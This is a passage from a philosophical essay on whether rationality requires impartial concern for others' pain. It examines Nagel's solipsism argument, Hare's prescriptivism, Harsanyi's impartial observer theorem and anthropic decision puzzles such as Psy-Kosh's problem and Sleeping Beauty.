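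So Martin has a principled reason to treat persons and times differently, and he can keep his position without contradicting himself. But Brink hasn't shown that others must accept that reason. Automatic compensation favours the filling only if gains and losses belong to whole lives, and someone willing to discount his own future will not accept that.

### An agent for the moment

Other philosophers accept the conclusion that Brink wants to avoid. Builes's argument about Sleeping Beauty relied on time-slice rationality, which Hedden defends in *Time-Slice Rationality* with the example of Fickle Frank. Frank is a physicist who changes his preferred interpretation of quantum mechanics three times between breakfast and teatime without learning anything new. He seems irrational, whereas a dozen physicists who defend a dozen interpretations at a conference do not. Hedden thinks that the physicists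 can rationally disagree only because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they would have to agree too. On this view, the contrast doesn't show that a person has to agree with himself in a way that he doesn't have to agree with his colleagues.

He supports this with a puzzle about identity. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. But we can work out from Lefty's evidence alone what she ought to believe, without settling whether she is Pre.

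Hedden's article is about belief. In his book, *Reasons without persons*, he extends the approach to action and argues that what it is rational to do should not depend on one's past beliefs or actions. Neither claim is a theory of whose pain matters, but the teletransporter is a problem for Martin. Suppose he is about to step into it, and a filling now would spare both duplicates a toothache next year. He can't tell whether the filling is worth it until he knows whether either duplicate will be him. An impartial person would have the filling whatever the answer, and a man guided by his present aims would only need to know whether he cares about the duplicates. This counts against egoism but, once again, doesn't favour either rival over the other, because if my relation to my later self is like my relation to a stranger, I might owe concern to both or to neither.

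Critics doubt that rationality concerns only single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement of rationality spans time, namely that we fill in the details of our partial plans. If I have decided to see the dentist next week, I should at some point choose a day. A mind that never did this would fail at most large undertakings, whatever its goals, so there is a good case that a capable mind must coordinate with its later self. But it need not care about the later self's comfort, since a man can plan carefully for fifty years to save Venice and ruin his health doing it.

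### Can evolution break the tie?

If the comparison between persons and times leaves the choice open, an evolutionary argument might still discredit one of the options. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use such an argument to resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. They begin with a challenge from the philosopher Sharon Street, who argues that natural selection has shaped our beliefs about value. If it didn't tend to make those beliefs true, most of them are unjustified. If it did, we need an explanation of how believing the truth about value helped our ancestors survive.

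As Crisp describes their argument, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that Street's challenge undermines egoism but not benevolence. Impartial concern for everyone would not have helped our ancestors to survive, but the ability to reason would have, and creatures who can reason may come to see truths that are of no use to them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also find support for universal benevolence among leading thinkers in several traditions, including Judaism, Confucianism and Buddhism, as one would expect if reason leads people to it.

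Crisp objects that evolution wouldn't produce pure egoism either. It would tend to favour people who care about both themselves and their relatives. A parent who let his children suffer 3 units of pain to spare himself 1 would be following the egoist's principle, but he would probably have fewer surviving descendants. If benevolence gains credibility because selection doesn't explain it, so does egoism. Even if some bias towards oneself is useful for survival, that doesn't discredit egoism, since arithmetic is useful for survival too and we don't doubt that 7 + 5 = 12 on that account. The agreement among the traditions does little to help the case against egoism, because they mostly base their benevolence on roles and reciprocity, and an egoist can point out that they also allow or even require some self-love.

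Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, also rejects the argument. A further difficulty is that natural selection easily explains why we think pain is bad. If such an explanation discredits a belief, it discredits this one, and then the stranger's 3 units give nobody a reason to do anything. If the belief is still justified because it is obvious on reflection, Martin can say it is just as obvious that he has a special reason to avoid his own pain.

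Crisp has nevertheless moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings are willing to sacrifice value for no reason. On the other, they give up their own good for others and attach no importance to who gets it. He doubts the rationality of the wasteful beings more than that of the selfless ones. He also thinks egoism depends on a view of the self that we may reject on reflection. If only moments of consciousness existed, we could still say it would be better if they contained less pain, but it would be harder to say that this was better *for Martin*.

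Martin can agree that the selfless beings are perfectly rational, since his position is only that reason doesn't require him to join them. Crisp doesn't claim to have proved Martin wrong. He thinks philosophers who disagree with equally competent peers should suspend judgement, however convincing their own position still seems.

The argument from evolution discredits a belief by tracing it to a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true. Even if it succeeded, it would apply only to minds that had evolved. If one of Lewis's gods had no ancestors and still preferred his own comfort to that of the god on the other mountain, the argument would not discredit his preference.

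## The charge that the egoist is a solipsist in practice

A proof that egoism is inconsistent would apply to every mind, unlike an argument from evolution. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel tried to show that nobody can fully accept that other people are real and remain an egoist. If he had succeeded, anyone who fully took the factual step would also have had to take most of the value step.

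Martin, who had his tooth filled but refused to give blood, doesn't believe that he is the only person in the world. Nagel complained that people like Martin decide what to do as if no one else existed, and he called this practical solipsism.

### The man with gouty toes

In Nagel's example, T. N. is Nagel himself, who has gout, and someone is about to step on his foot. He can think "I have a reason to move my foot". He can also think "T. N. has a reason to move his foot", which he could believe without knowing that he is T. N. To get from this impersonal judgment to the first-person one, he has to add what he calls the basic personal premise, "I am T. N."

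Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the structure of the self*, follows the argument closely. It comes down to six steps:

1. To accept that you are one person among others who are equally real, you must be able to think everything you think about yourself from an impersonal standpoint, "without loss of content". All that this standpoint leaves out is which person you are.
2. The judgment "I have a reason to move my foot" has motivational content. To make it is to accept a justification for moving the foot, and that is enough to explain why you move it.
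3. The impersonal judgment "T. N. has a reason to move his foot" must therefore have the same motivational content, even before you add that you are T. N.
4. If the reason is agent-relative, the impersonal judgment has no such content. That T. N. has a reason to protect his own toes justifies nothing for you until you add "I am T. N."
5. So if you act on a purely agent-relative reason, you accept a justification that disappears when you think of yourself as merely someone. You do not fully accept that you are one person among others.
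6. Anyone who does fully accept this must treat all reasons as agent-neutral.

If the argument works, the pain in T. N.'s toes gives everybody, including the man whose heel is on them, a reason to want the foot moved, and the stranger's 3 units of pain give Martin a reason to roll up his sleeve.

Nagel had already applied the same method to time. According to Piper, he began with judgments about what I have reason to do now, extended them to judgments that favour no particular time, and then to judgments that favour no particular person. Martin went to the dentist, so he would pass the test for times, but he would fail the test for persons.

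Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, gives a more familiar version of the argument. Suppose Martin is tormenting a stranger, and somebody asks how he would like it if a stranger did that to him. According to Nagel, Martin would resent it as well as dislike it, and in resenting it he would think that his tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason is just that Martin doesn't like it. But to the tormentor, Martin is only some person or other. So Martin must think that a person's dislike of being tormented is a reason for other people to stop.

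A consistent universal egoist would have to give up resentment. He could hate being tormented, fight back and call the police, but he would think his tormentor had no reason to stop unless stopping was in the tormentor's own interest. Hardly anyone could keep this up, which is some evidence that hardly anyone is a universal egoist. But a man who managed it would not be treating his tormentor as unreal.

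### The runner on first base

Nicholas Sturgeon criticised the six-step argument in *Altruism, solipsism, and the objectivity of reasons* (1974). Thomas (2026) reports these criticisms in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*. The one he considers most devastating concerns the claim in step 4 that an agent-relative reason loses its motivational content when stated impersonally.

A baseball player believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second, and that this reason is agent-relative, since the fielders have no reason to help. His belief may well move him to run, because he also knows that he is the runner. To rule out this kind of motivation, Nagel has to assume that people who take up the impersonal standpoint set aside their knowledge of who they are. He also has to assume that a belief about reasons can move someone only if they recognise it as a belief about their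 own reasons, or can infer one from it. Without that second assumption, nothing explains why the player's belief should stop moving him when he forgets that he is the runner.

But if both assumptions are true, no impersonal judgment can move anybody. Suppose Martin is converted to altruism and believes that everyone has a reason to spare the stranger pain. This belief can move him only if he concludes "so *I* have a reason to spare him pain", but he may not use the word "I" from the impersonal standpoint. An altruist therefore fails Nagel's test too. The argument needs the two assumptions to support step 4, but they make step 3's requirement impossible for anyone to meet.

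According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel abandoned the argument because of Sturgeon's objections, perhaps too soon. Korsgaard describes Nagel as retreating in stages. In a postscript to the book, Nagel wrote that the argument shows only that an agent-neutral reason corresponds to every agent-relative one, and that the agent-relative reason might "retain some independent force". This concession already gives up the value step. Suppose Martin's 1 unit of pain gives everyone a reason of strength 1 to prevent it, and the stranger's 3 units give everyone a reason of strength 3. If Martin has a further reason of strength 2.5 to avoid his own pain, his reasons total 3.5 against the stranger's 3, and he may refuse the nurse.

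By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel thought that some agent-relative reasons had no agent-neutral counterpart. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do so, although nobody else has any reason to help him. Korsgaard traces this change to a well-known criticism, pressed by the philosopher Bernard Williams, that utilitarianism leaves people too little room for the projects and attachments that give them a reason to care about their own lives.

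### Somebody ought to pick up the rubbish

Even if Nagel's test were fair, someone who failed it might not be a solipsist. Piper considers a woman who sincerely believes that someone ought to clean up the neighbourhood garbage, but does nothing until she realises that this someone is her. Her impersonal judgment doesn't move her, because she thinks of herself as *me* and of other people as "someone". Nagel would say that she is dissociated from the impersonal standpoint. Yet she may feel strong sympathy for her neighbours and have a vivid sense of their reality. Piper concludes that the woman's concern for others rests on feeling, which is not enough for the impersonal altruism Nagel had in mind, but is enough to show that she isn't a solipsist.

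Piper grants that people who take up the impersonal standpoint towards themselves undermine their grounds for solipsism, and she thinks Nagel strictly needs only this weaker claim. But it can't be used against Martin. If it is true, anyone who sees himself impersonally has reason to believe in others, whereas the charge against Martin depends on the converse, that anyone who believes in others must be moved by what he sees impersonally.

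Piper also questions whether the content of a judgment can guarantee that anyone accepts it as a justification. Accepting a justification is an event in one person's mind at a particular time, and it may not happen even when the judgment is impersonal and well supported. She argues that if it always happened, the result would be too strong, because someone who accepted a justification for acting every time they saw an agent-neutral reason could never justify declining to help. There is always such a reason.

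### An observer who jumps into someone's head

Thomas, an undergraduate at Cambridge, thinks that Nagel went wrong by making people forget who they are. To fix this, he includes everyone's sense of self in the description of the world. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about every mind, including that A feels like A and B feels like B, and who controls what everybody does. The observer would have no reason to make A serve A's interests rather than B's. A might protest that A's happiness is *his*, but B can say the same about B's, and the observer has already taken both feelings into account.

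Now the observer jumps into one of their minds at random and turns out to be A. It seems to have gained a reason to look after A. Thomas asks what it has learned. If the answer is "I am now having A's experiences", this means only that A is having A's experiences, because "I" now refers to A. The description already included that. Thomas concludes that the observer has learned no new fact that could support a special reason. If solipsism were true, there would be such a fact, because A's pain would be the only pain. So in his view, anyone who gives extra weight to their own interests is treating other people's experiences as less real.

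Thomas is right that the jump reveals nothing new about the world. Each of Lewis's two gods would also learn nothing new about the world by finding out which god he was, though Lewis still counted this as knowledge. But Thomas's reasoning conflicts with something else he accepts. He agrees that A needs to know which body he controls, because this determines what he can choose. Yet the observer's description already included the fact that A can wiggle A's toes, so "I can wiggle these toes" adds nothing to it. If that thought may still guide A's choice, "this pain will be mine" can't be ruled out merely because it adds nothing either. Thomas needs a separate argument that one's position can determine one's options but not one's reasons.

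The observer also has no reason to prevent anyone's pain. Thomas says that it treats A and B alike only because it has no reason to do otherwise, not because it has a reason to promote everybody's interests. So it might leave A and B to suffer equally, or toss a coin. It would choose the smaller total of pain only if we gave it the aim of reducing pain whoever has it, which Martin refuses to adopt.

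### What the universal egoist denies

As a universal egoist, Martin thinks that everyone should pursue their own good, and he can apply this principle to the observer's complete description without disputing a line of it:

| | The universal egoist's answer |
|---|---|
| Are A's pain and B's pain equally real? | Yes |
| Does B have as full a sense of self as A? | Yes |
| Is there any fact about the world that makes A special? | No |
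| What should A aim at? | A's good |
| What should B aim at? | B's good |

The last two answers differ because, as with any agent-relative reason, they depend on how the pain is related to the person deciding, not on a hidden fact about A. The observer knows whose pain is whose, so it could work out what A and B should each do under universal egoism without being either of them.

An all-knowing spectator at a chess match knows that the white king is exactly as real as the black one, and has no reason to favour either. If the spectator takes over White's seat, nothing on the board changes, but the spectator now has a reason to attack the black king. The example shows that a principle can give people different aims without misrepresenting any fact. It doesn't show that Martin's principle is true, because Thomas could reply that the reason to attack comes from the game, and that nobody has to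 play.

Thomas's argument, like Sidgwick's, works only against an egoist who claims that his own good matters from everyone's point of view, and Martin does not claim this. His egoism does not require him to be more real than anybody else, so it is wrong to charge him with solipsism, in theory or in practice.

### Pain without an owner

Nagel's later argument is narrower. When you are in pain, you don't want to be rid of it because this would reduce the amount of pain in the world. But Nagel holds that you don't need the thought that the pain is *yours*, either. If you lost all idea of yourself as distinct from other people, you could still tell at once how bad the pain was. The dog in Ruth's waiting room may have no such idea, and its claw still hurts. So when you later consider the pain from outside, you can judge that "*This experience* ought not to go on, whoever is having it" without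 suppressing any reference to its owner.

Nagel imagines two patients with severe burns in neighbouring beds. One understands why each of them has a reason to take a painkiller for his own pain, but asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want anything. Nagel calls the question crazy and answers that the neighbour's pain gives him a reason because it is just as awful as his own. Nagel thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says that pain is bad only for its owner.

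One can notice that a thing is bad, however, without noticing everything its badness depends on. A traveller can feel that a suitcase is heavy without thinking about the Earth's gravity, though the suitcase would weigh a sixth as much on the Moon. Perry's man with the mug of beer can reach for it without having to represent himself in thought, because he already sees things from where he stands. A man with toothache may likewise not need the thought "mine", because he cannot feel anybody else's teeth. Even Nagel's sentence begins with "this", and the sufferer knows which experience it refers to because he is having it.

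In *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, Stuart Rachels (2002) concludes that all but one of the arguments he examines fail utterly. He rejects the claim that egoism is refuted by the fact that my pain would seem bad to me even if I couldn't think about its relation to me. That argument relies only on the absence of a thought, while the one he thinks provides some grounds for rejecting egoism relies on something I seem to find by introspection. When I attend to my pain, I seem to find a reason to end it that has nothing to do with its being mine.

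To find out whether it matters whose pain it is, one would want to compare one's own pain with an equal pain belonging to someone else, but introspection reveals only one's own. Martin can look inward and find a strong reason to end the pain in his jaw, yet be unable to say whether that reason would remain if the pain were someone else's. Someone who is sure that it would remain has evidence that Martin lacks, and Martin is not being careless with the evidence he has.

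Even if Nagel is right that everyone has a reason to want the stranger spared, we still need to know whether such reasons can be added together. Korsgaard distinguishes two ways in which suffering could be bad for everyone. It might be bad in itself, or "period", in Nagel's phrase. Or it might be bad for the sufferer and *therefore* matter to the rest of us, because of our relations to one another. Korsgaard prefers the second view, on which it is natural to deny that values can be added across people. Suppose Ruth could spare Omar 2 units of pain, or spare three strangers 1 unit each. The value step implies that she should help the strangers. Korsgaard's view doesn't, because nobody suffers the total of 3. Ruth could therefore take everybody's pain seriously without taking the value step.

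### Saying "ought" and meaning it for everyone

Universal egoism faces a further difficulty if moral judgments express what the speaker wants. Suppose that Jones and Smith are competing for a job. A universal egoist says that each ought to get it for himself. If "ought" expresses a wish, the egoist wants two things that cannot both happen. Brian Medlin raised a problem of this kind for egoists in 1957, and the Stanford Encyclopedia credits James Dreier with seeing that it extends to agent-relative principles in general. If the objection is sound, it also counts against the belief that everyone should put their own children first. Martin can reply that he is only describing what reasons people have, and that he does not want his rivals to act on theirs.

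The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare denied that anyone could use the moral "ought" in such a detached way. On his account, a moral judgment is a *universal prescription*. To say that I ought to do something is to prescribe that it be done in every situation with the same general features, whichever position I occupy in it. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he describes a man who is owed money by one person and owes money to another, where the law lets creditors jail their debtors. The man wants to say that he ought to have his debtor jailed, but this commits him to prescribing that his own creditor jail him. He is not prepared to do that, so he has to withdraw the judgment.

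Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) turns this into an argument for giving everyone's preferences equal weight. Suppose Martin says that he ought to refuse the nurse. He must then prescribe the same refusal for an imaginary case in which he is the stranger, with the stranger's pain and aversion to it. Hare holds that if Martin fully knows what that pain is like, he will want it prevented in the imaginary case as strongly as the stranger wants it prevented in the actual one. Martin's reluctance to face the needle has a strength of 1, and his new wish about the imaginary case has a strength of 3. Since one prescription has to cover both cases, he must follow the stronger wish and conclude that he ought to give blood.

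The person Hare calls the fanatic can hold out, because he cares so much about some ideal that he would prescribe acting on it even if he were its victim. Hare's example is a Nazi who sincerely wants to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Few egoists have such ideals, and Martin does not, since he would certainly want blood if he ever needed it.

His way out is to stop making moral judgments. He can tell the nurse "No, thank you, I don't want to", which prescribes nothing for anybody else. Hare calls a person who does this consistently an *amoralist* and accepts that he does not contradict himself. When Martin imagines himself as the stranger, he forms a wish about a hypothetical case, and only a universal prescription extends that wish to the actual one. Without such a prescription, he can know exactly how bad the stranger's pain is, want it prevented if he were ever in the stranger's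 place, and still go home without helping.

Hare could still offer Martin advice. He argues that if we were raising a child purely for the child's own good, we would do well to give it moral dispositions, because it is hard to enjoy the benefits of seeming decent without being decent. That is a good reason for most people, who depend on other people's trust and are poor at faking decency. But it appeals to Martin's own interests, and it weakens the better he is at pretending and the less he needs other people.

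## Choosing before one knows which person or copy one will be

When Martin refuses the nurse, he knows that he is the one facing the needle. Suppose instead that he has to decide whether the donor should give blood without knowing whether he is the donor or the stranger, with an even chance of each. If the donor gives, Martin can expect 0.5 units of pain, half of the needle's 1. If the donor refuses, he can expect 1.5, half of the stranger's 3. As an egoist, he should want the donor to give.

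Here the probability step replaces the value step. Someone who assumes an equal chance of being each person, and cares only about himself, makes the same choice as someone who weighs everyone's pain equally. The economist John Harsanyi turned this idea into a theorem.

### Harsanyi's observer

Harsanyi published his first version in 1953, but another economist, William Vickrey, had sketched the same argument in 1945. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, explains how the two versions differ. Vickrey's observer knows how a society distributes income but not which income is his, and he judges by his own tastes. Harsanyi's observer has "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual" (quoted in *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*), and he takes on that individual's tastes as well as the income.

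The theorem has four assumptions. Let *x* and *y* be two ways of arranging a society of *n* people.

1. The observer's preferences among risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory. We can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that he always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
2. *x* is morally better than *y* if and only if the observer would prefer a 1/*n* chance of being each person in *x* to a 1/*n* chance of being each person in *y*.
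3. When he compares being a particular person in *x* with being the same person in *y*, he prefers whichever that person prefers.
4. All observers make the same comparisons between different people, such as whether it is better to be Ruth in *x* or Omar in *y*.

Let *u*ⱼ(*x*) be the observer's utility for being person *j* in *x*. By the first two assumptions, the moral value of *x* is

*W*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × [*u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)].

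The third assumption ensures that *u*ⱼ ranks the arrangements as person *j* does, and the fourth gives every observer the same formula. If the population is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest total.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out that Sidgwick and Hare assumed that one should add up different people's welfare, whereas Harsanyi argued for it. His argument also avoids Korsgaard's worry that nobody suffers the total, because the observer adds up the welfare he would have in each place he might occupy, much as a gambler adds up the possible results of a bet.

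Suppose that policy A gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 0, and policy B gives them 5 each. A self-interested chooser with a one-third chance of being each person values A at 6 and B at 5, so he picks A. If he is just as self-interested but knows that he is the third person, he picks B, which gives him 5 instead of 0.

### Where the assumptions give way

Ignorance alone doesn't lead to equal weighting. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, Rawls did not allow his choosers to use probabilities and required them to pick the option whose worst position is best. Under that rule, they would choose B.

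Even an observer who uses probabilities need not make them equal. Mongin notes that Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance, and then from ignorance to equal chances, and he finds the second move especially easy to criticise. An observer who gave himself a 1/2 chance of being the third person and a 1/4 chance of being each of the others would value A at only 4.5 and choose B. Weatherson found the same gap in Elga's argument about Dr Evil. We could close it by stipulating that an impartial observer treats everyone equally, but Mongin thinks this would weaken the argument, which was meant to show that impartiality leads to equal treatment.

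The observers may also disagree with one another. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich and anxious banker would rather be a poor and light-hearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and anxious. They disagree even though both know everything relevant, including what each life is like, whereas Harsanyi believed that observers with enough knowledge of psychology would make the same comparisons. Without the fourth assumption, each observer has his own average to maximise, and the theorem doesn't determine whose to use.

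Expected utility theory derives these numbers from choices between gambles, so they reflect how much risk a person would run to get something, which may not match how much good it would do them. Suppose that 9, 5 and 0 are amounts of welfare, and that the observer is so cautious that the utility of each amount is its square root. A then has an expected utility of 2 and B about 2.24, so he picks B, although A contains more welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark concluded that Harsanyi's theorems have little to do with utilitarianism.

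One reply, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk attribute to the philosopher John Broome, is that amounts of welfare may have no meaning until we define them, and that we are free to define them using gambles. They compare this to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could mean that its sides are twice as long or that its volume is twice as large. This reply preserves the sum but makes it partly a matter of definition. Mongin concludes that nothing can make the theorem bridge the whole gap between impartiality and utilitarianism.

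### What could hold the third person to it

Even if we grant all four assumptions, the third person, who gets nothing under A, can accept that A is morally better in Harsanyi's sense and still vote for B. Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from their moral ones, and the theorem is about their moral preferences but doesn't imply that anyone should act on them.

People do sometimes bind themselves before they know how things will turn out. A healthy woman who bought insurance last year can't ask for her premium back on the ground that she now knows she didn't need it. But she signed a contract. Martin has never been ignorant of which person he was, and he has signed nothing. He can agree that he would have voted for giving blood if he had been ignorant, just as someone can agree that a horse was a good bet without owing the bookmaker a stake he never placed. (Someone who thinks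 that there is only one subject could reply that the ignorance is real.)

If Martin were about to be copied, he would actually have to choose in advance. Suppose a machine will scan him tonight while he sleeps and build two duplicates. Three men will wake up in rooms 1, 2 and 3, all remembering this evening. Before he falls asleep, Martin can choose policy A, which gives the men in rooms 1 and 2 a utility of 9 each and the man in room 3 nothing, or policy B, which gives each man 5. If he thinks he has an equal chance of waking up as each man, or cares equally about all three, he will choose A.

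In the morning, the man in room 3 will see the number on his door and wish he could change the order. Martin can predict this tonight, so he has a reason to make the order irrevocable. The man in room 3 will remember signing it, so he can't protest that he never agreed to it.

This depends on which of the three men Martin counts as his future self. If he believes he will be only the man with his original body, and knows that this body will be in room 3, he will sign for B. The copying leaves him ignorant of who he will be only if he accepts that he might wake up as any of them.

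### Ten people and a coin

In Martin's case, the man in room 3 wants something different from the other two. A problem from Psy-Kosh, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, shows that learning one's position can upset a good plan even when everyone wants the same thing. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a simplified version.

Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms. An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks one of them at random as a "decider", and if it lands tails, he picks nine. He tells each person whether they are a decider, but not how many others there are. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say "nay", he gives a charity $700. If they all say "yea", he gives $1,000 after tails but only $100 after heads. If they disagree, he gives nothing.

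Beforehand, the ten can work out that always saying "yea" would raise 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = $550 on average. Saying "nay" would raise $700, so they agree on "nay". But if the experimenter then tells you that you are a decider, you should be 90 per cent confident of tails, because you were nine times as likely to be a decider after tails as after heads. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, while "nay" is still worth $700. Every decider can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

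| What you know | Value of a plan to say "yea" | Value of a plan to say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 550 | 700 |
| You are a decider | 910 | 700 |
| You are not a decider | 190 | 700 |

Nobody has made a mistake about the coin. Some of the forum's members look for the error in the $910, which assumes that the other deciders will switch to "yea" if you do. If you assume instead that they will stick to the plan, "yea" gets the charity $100 after heads and nothing after tails, an average of $10. And if your reasoning does lead the others to switch, it also determines what happens when somebody else is the only decider and you have no decision to make. The bottom row of the table covers those cases. You are as likely to be in that row as in the row above it, so the overall average for "yea" is $550, halfway between $910 and $190.

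Another suggestion is to keep the 90 per cent credence in tails but take only a share of the responsibility. After tails you are one of nine deciders, so you count a ninth of the donation as your doing. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and "nay" 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. This also gives the right answer, which suggests that what a person should do depends on how much each decision counts as well as on their credence in tails.

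### Plans made before the evidence

In such cases, *updateless decision theory* has one choose a plan without using any evidence about one's position. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can read its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and perceptions, and it has to produce an output.

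McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement. Let *f* be a complete plan that assigns an output to every possible input. Before looking at its input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of each plan,

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum covers every possible history *E*, *U*(*E*) is the value of that history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the algorithm carries out *f*. It then finds the best plan and looks up the output for the input it has actually received. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the plan with "nay" as the answer for deciders is worth 700 and the plan with "yea" is worth 550, so the algorithm says "nay". Hearing that it is a decider tells it which line of the plan to read, but gives it no reason to write a new one. *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up the idea for someone who has copies: "You're all your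 copies at once."

An ordinary reasoner who switches to "yea" makes the charity poorer, which is a worse result by standards that all ten people share, and anyone could have predicted this before the coin landed. This is a failure of capability, like the losing bets O'Leary makes in the trunk of his car. A failure is harder to find when people want different things. One forum member imagines two people who don't care about each other. A coin picks one of them, and the experimenter asks that person to give up $100. If the person agrees, the other receives $10,000.

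Before the toss, a rule that whoever is asked should pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 to each of them. If they reason in exactly the same way, so that one's plan is also the other's, then under updateless decision theory both should pay. But the person who has lost the toss pays $100 and gets nothing in return, and so is in the same position as the third person under policy A.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sides with the loser, arguing that the only good reason to ignore what you have learned is that you expect a policy of ignoring it to help you in the future. A mind that foresees many coin tosses therefore has reason to make itself into one that pays, but a mind that has already lost the only toss, and made no commitment, would gain nothing by paying. Anyone who calls its refusal to pay irrational has to hold that it is bound by a plan it never made.

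### Two vaccines

Wei Dai has also questioned whether expected utility theory applies to uncertainty about who one is. Under the theory's *independence* axiom, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a chance *p* of A (and otherwise C) to the same chance of B (and otherwise C). This is reasonable if *p* is the probability that a certain possible world is the actual one. Only one world is actual, so what would have happened in the others shouldn't affect your preferences about what happens in this one.

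But if *p* is the probability of being at a certain place *within* a world, the other places are just as real, and what happens there may matter to you. In Wei Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

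Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to work. Then you should press C, because it guarantees success, while A and B each give you only an even chance. You can't work this out by asking how good it would be to get vaccine A if you are the original, because that depends on what the copy gets. You could instead evaluate the outcome for both of you, such as "we both get vaccine A". This outcome is the same whether you are the original or the copy, so you should press C even if you are 99 per cent sure that you are the original.

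Wei Dai suspects that "the probability of being at a location" will have to get its meaning from its use in some extended decision theory, and that until then it isn't clear what arguments over such probabilities are about. In his example, the observer's chance of being the third person affects his choice only because he wants good things for whichever person he turns out to be. Someone who already cared equally about all three people could compare totals of 18 and 15 and choose A without Harsanyi's lottery.

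### Beauty buys a coupon

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to do without probabilities of being at a location. He returns to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and asks what she should do rather than how confident she should be. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

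On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will make the same decision every time she wakes, since she won't be able to tell her awakenings apart. Suppose she pays £*x*. If she cares about the total gain over all her awakenings, the coupon's expected value is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she regards Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty as two people and cares about their average gain, it is

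½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*,

so she should buy only below £1/2. These are the prices one would expect from someone whose credence in tails was 2/3 or 1/2. But Armstrong has used nothing except the coin's ordinary probability and what Beauty cares about.

The choice of reference class, which caused trouble for self-sampling, also becomes a question about values. Suppose Beauty cares about the average gain over a population that includes *k* others, who don't buy coupons. Her highest price is then 2(1 + *k*)/(4 + 3*k*). This is £1/2 with no others and approaches £2/3 as *k* grows. If she includes the two awakenings of Neal's Prince, it is 60p, which matches the credence of 3/5 in tails she got from self-sampling with the Prince in her reference class. But in Armstrong's version she only has to decide whose gains she wants to average, which she may be able to do.

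Armstrong finds complete selfishness harder to define than altruism. He considers a version of the story in which the researchers toss the coin before either woman exists. After heads, they create either Beauty or her exact duplicate, Snow White, with equal probability, and after tails they create both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the woman with her own body, so she is indifferent to what happens if Snow White exists without her. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever woman exists after heads, since that woman has the same mind, but only about herself when both exist.

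| What Beauty cares about | Her gain after heads | Her gain after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total for all awakenings | −*x* | 2(1 − *x*) | £2/3 |
| The average for all awakenings | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Only her own body | −*x* or 0, equally likely | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |
| Her own mind, in one body at a time | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

Armstrong suspects that selfishness is unstable, because an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so. If he is right, some kinds of partiality would not last once an agent reflected on them. But an agent that redefined its boundaries to get better results need not become any kinder to those outside them.

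Armstrong needs principles of his own to get from Sunday's calculation to Monday's purchase. One is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. This covers the Beauties who care about a total or an average, since they want the same things on every day, but not selfish copies. Selfish copies may all think "everything to me!", but this makes them rivals, just as two people who both believe in "my country right or wrong" may end up fighting each other.

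A second principle is needed when there was no Sunday. This is that agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike, however their situation came about. Armstrong supports it by imagining that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her back her memories while she decides about the coupon. He thinks she would have no reason to pay, because nothing she could remember would help her decide.

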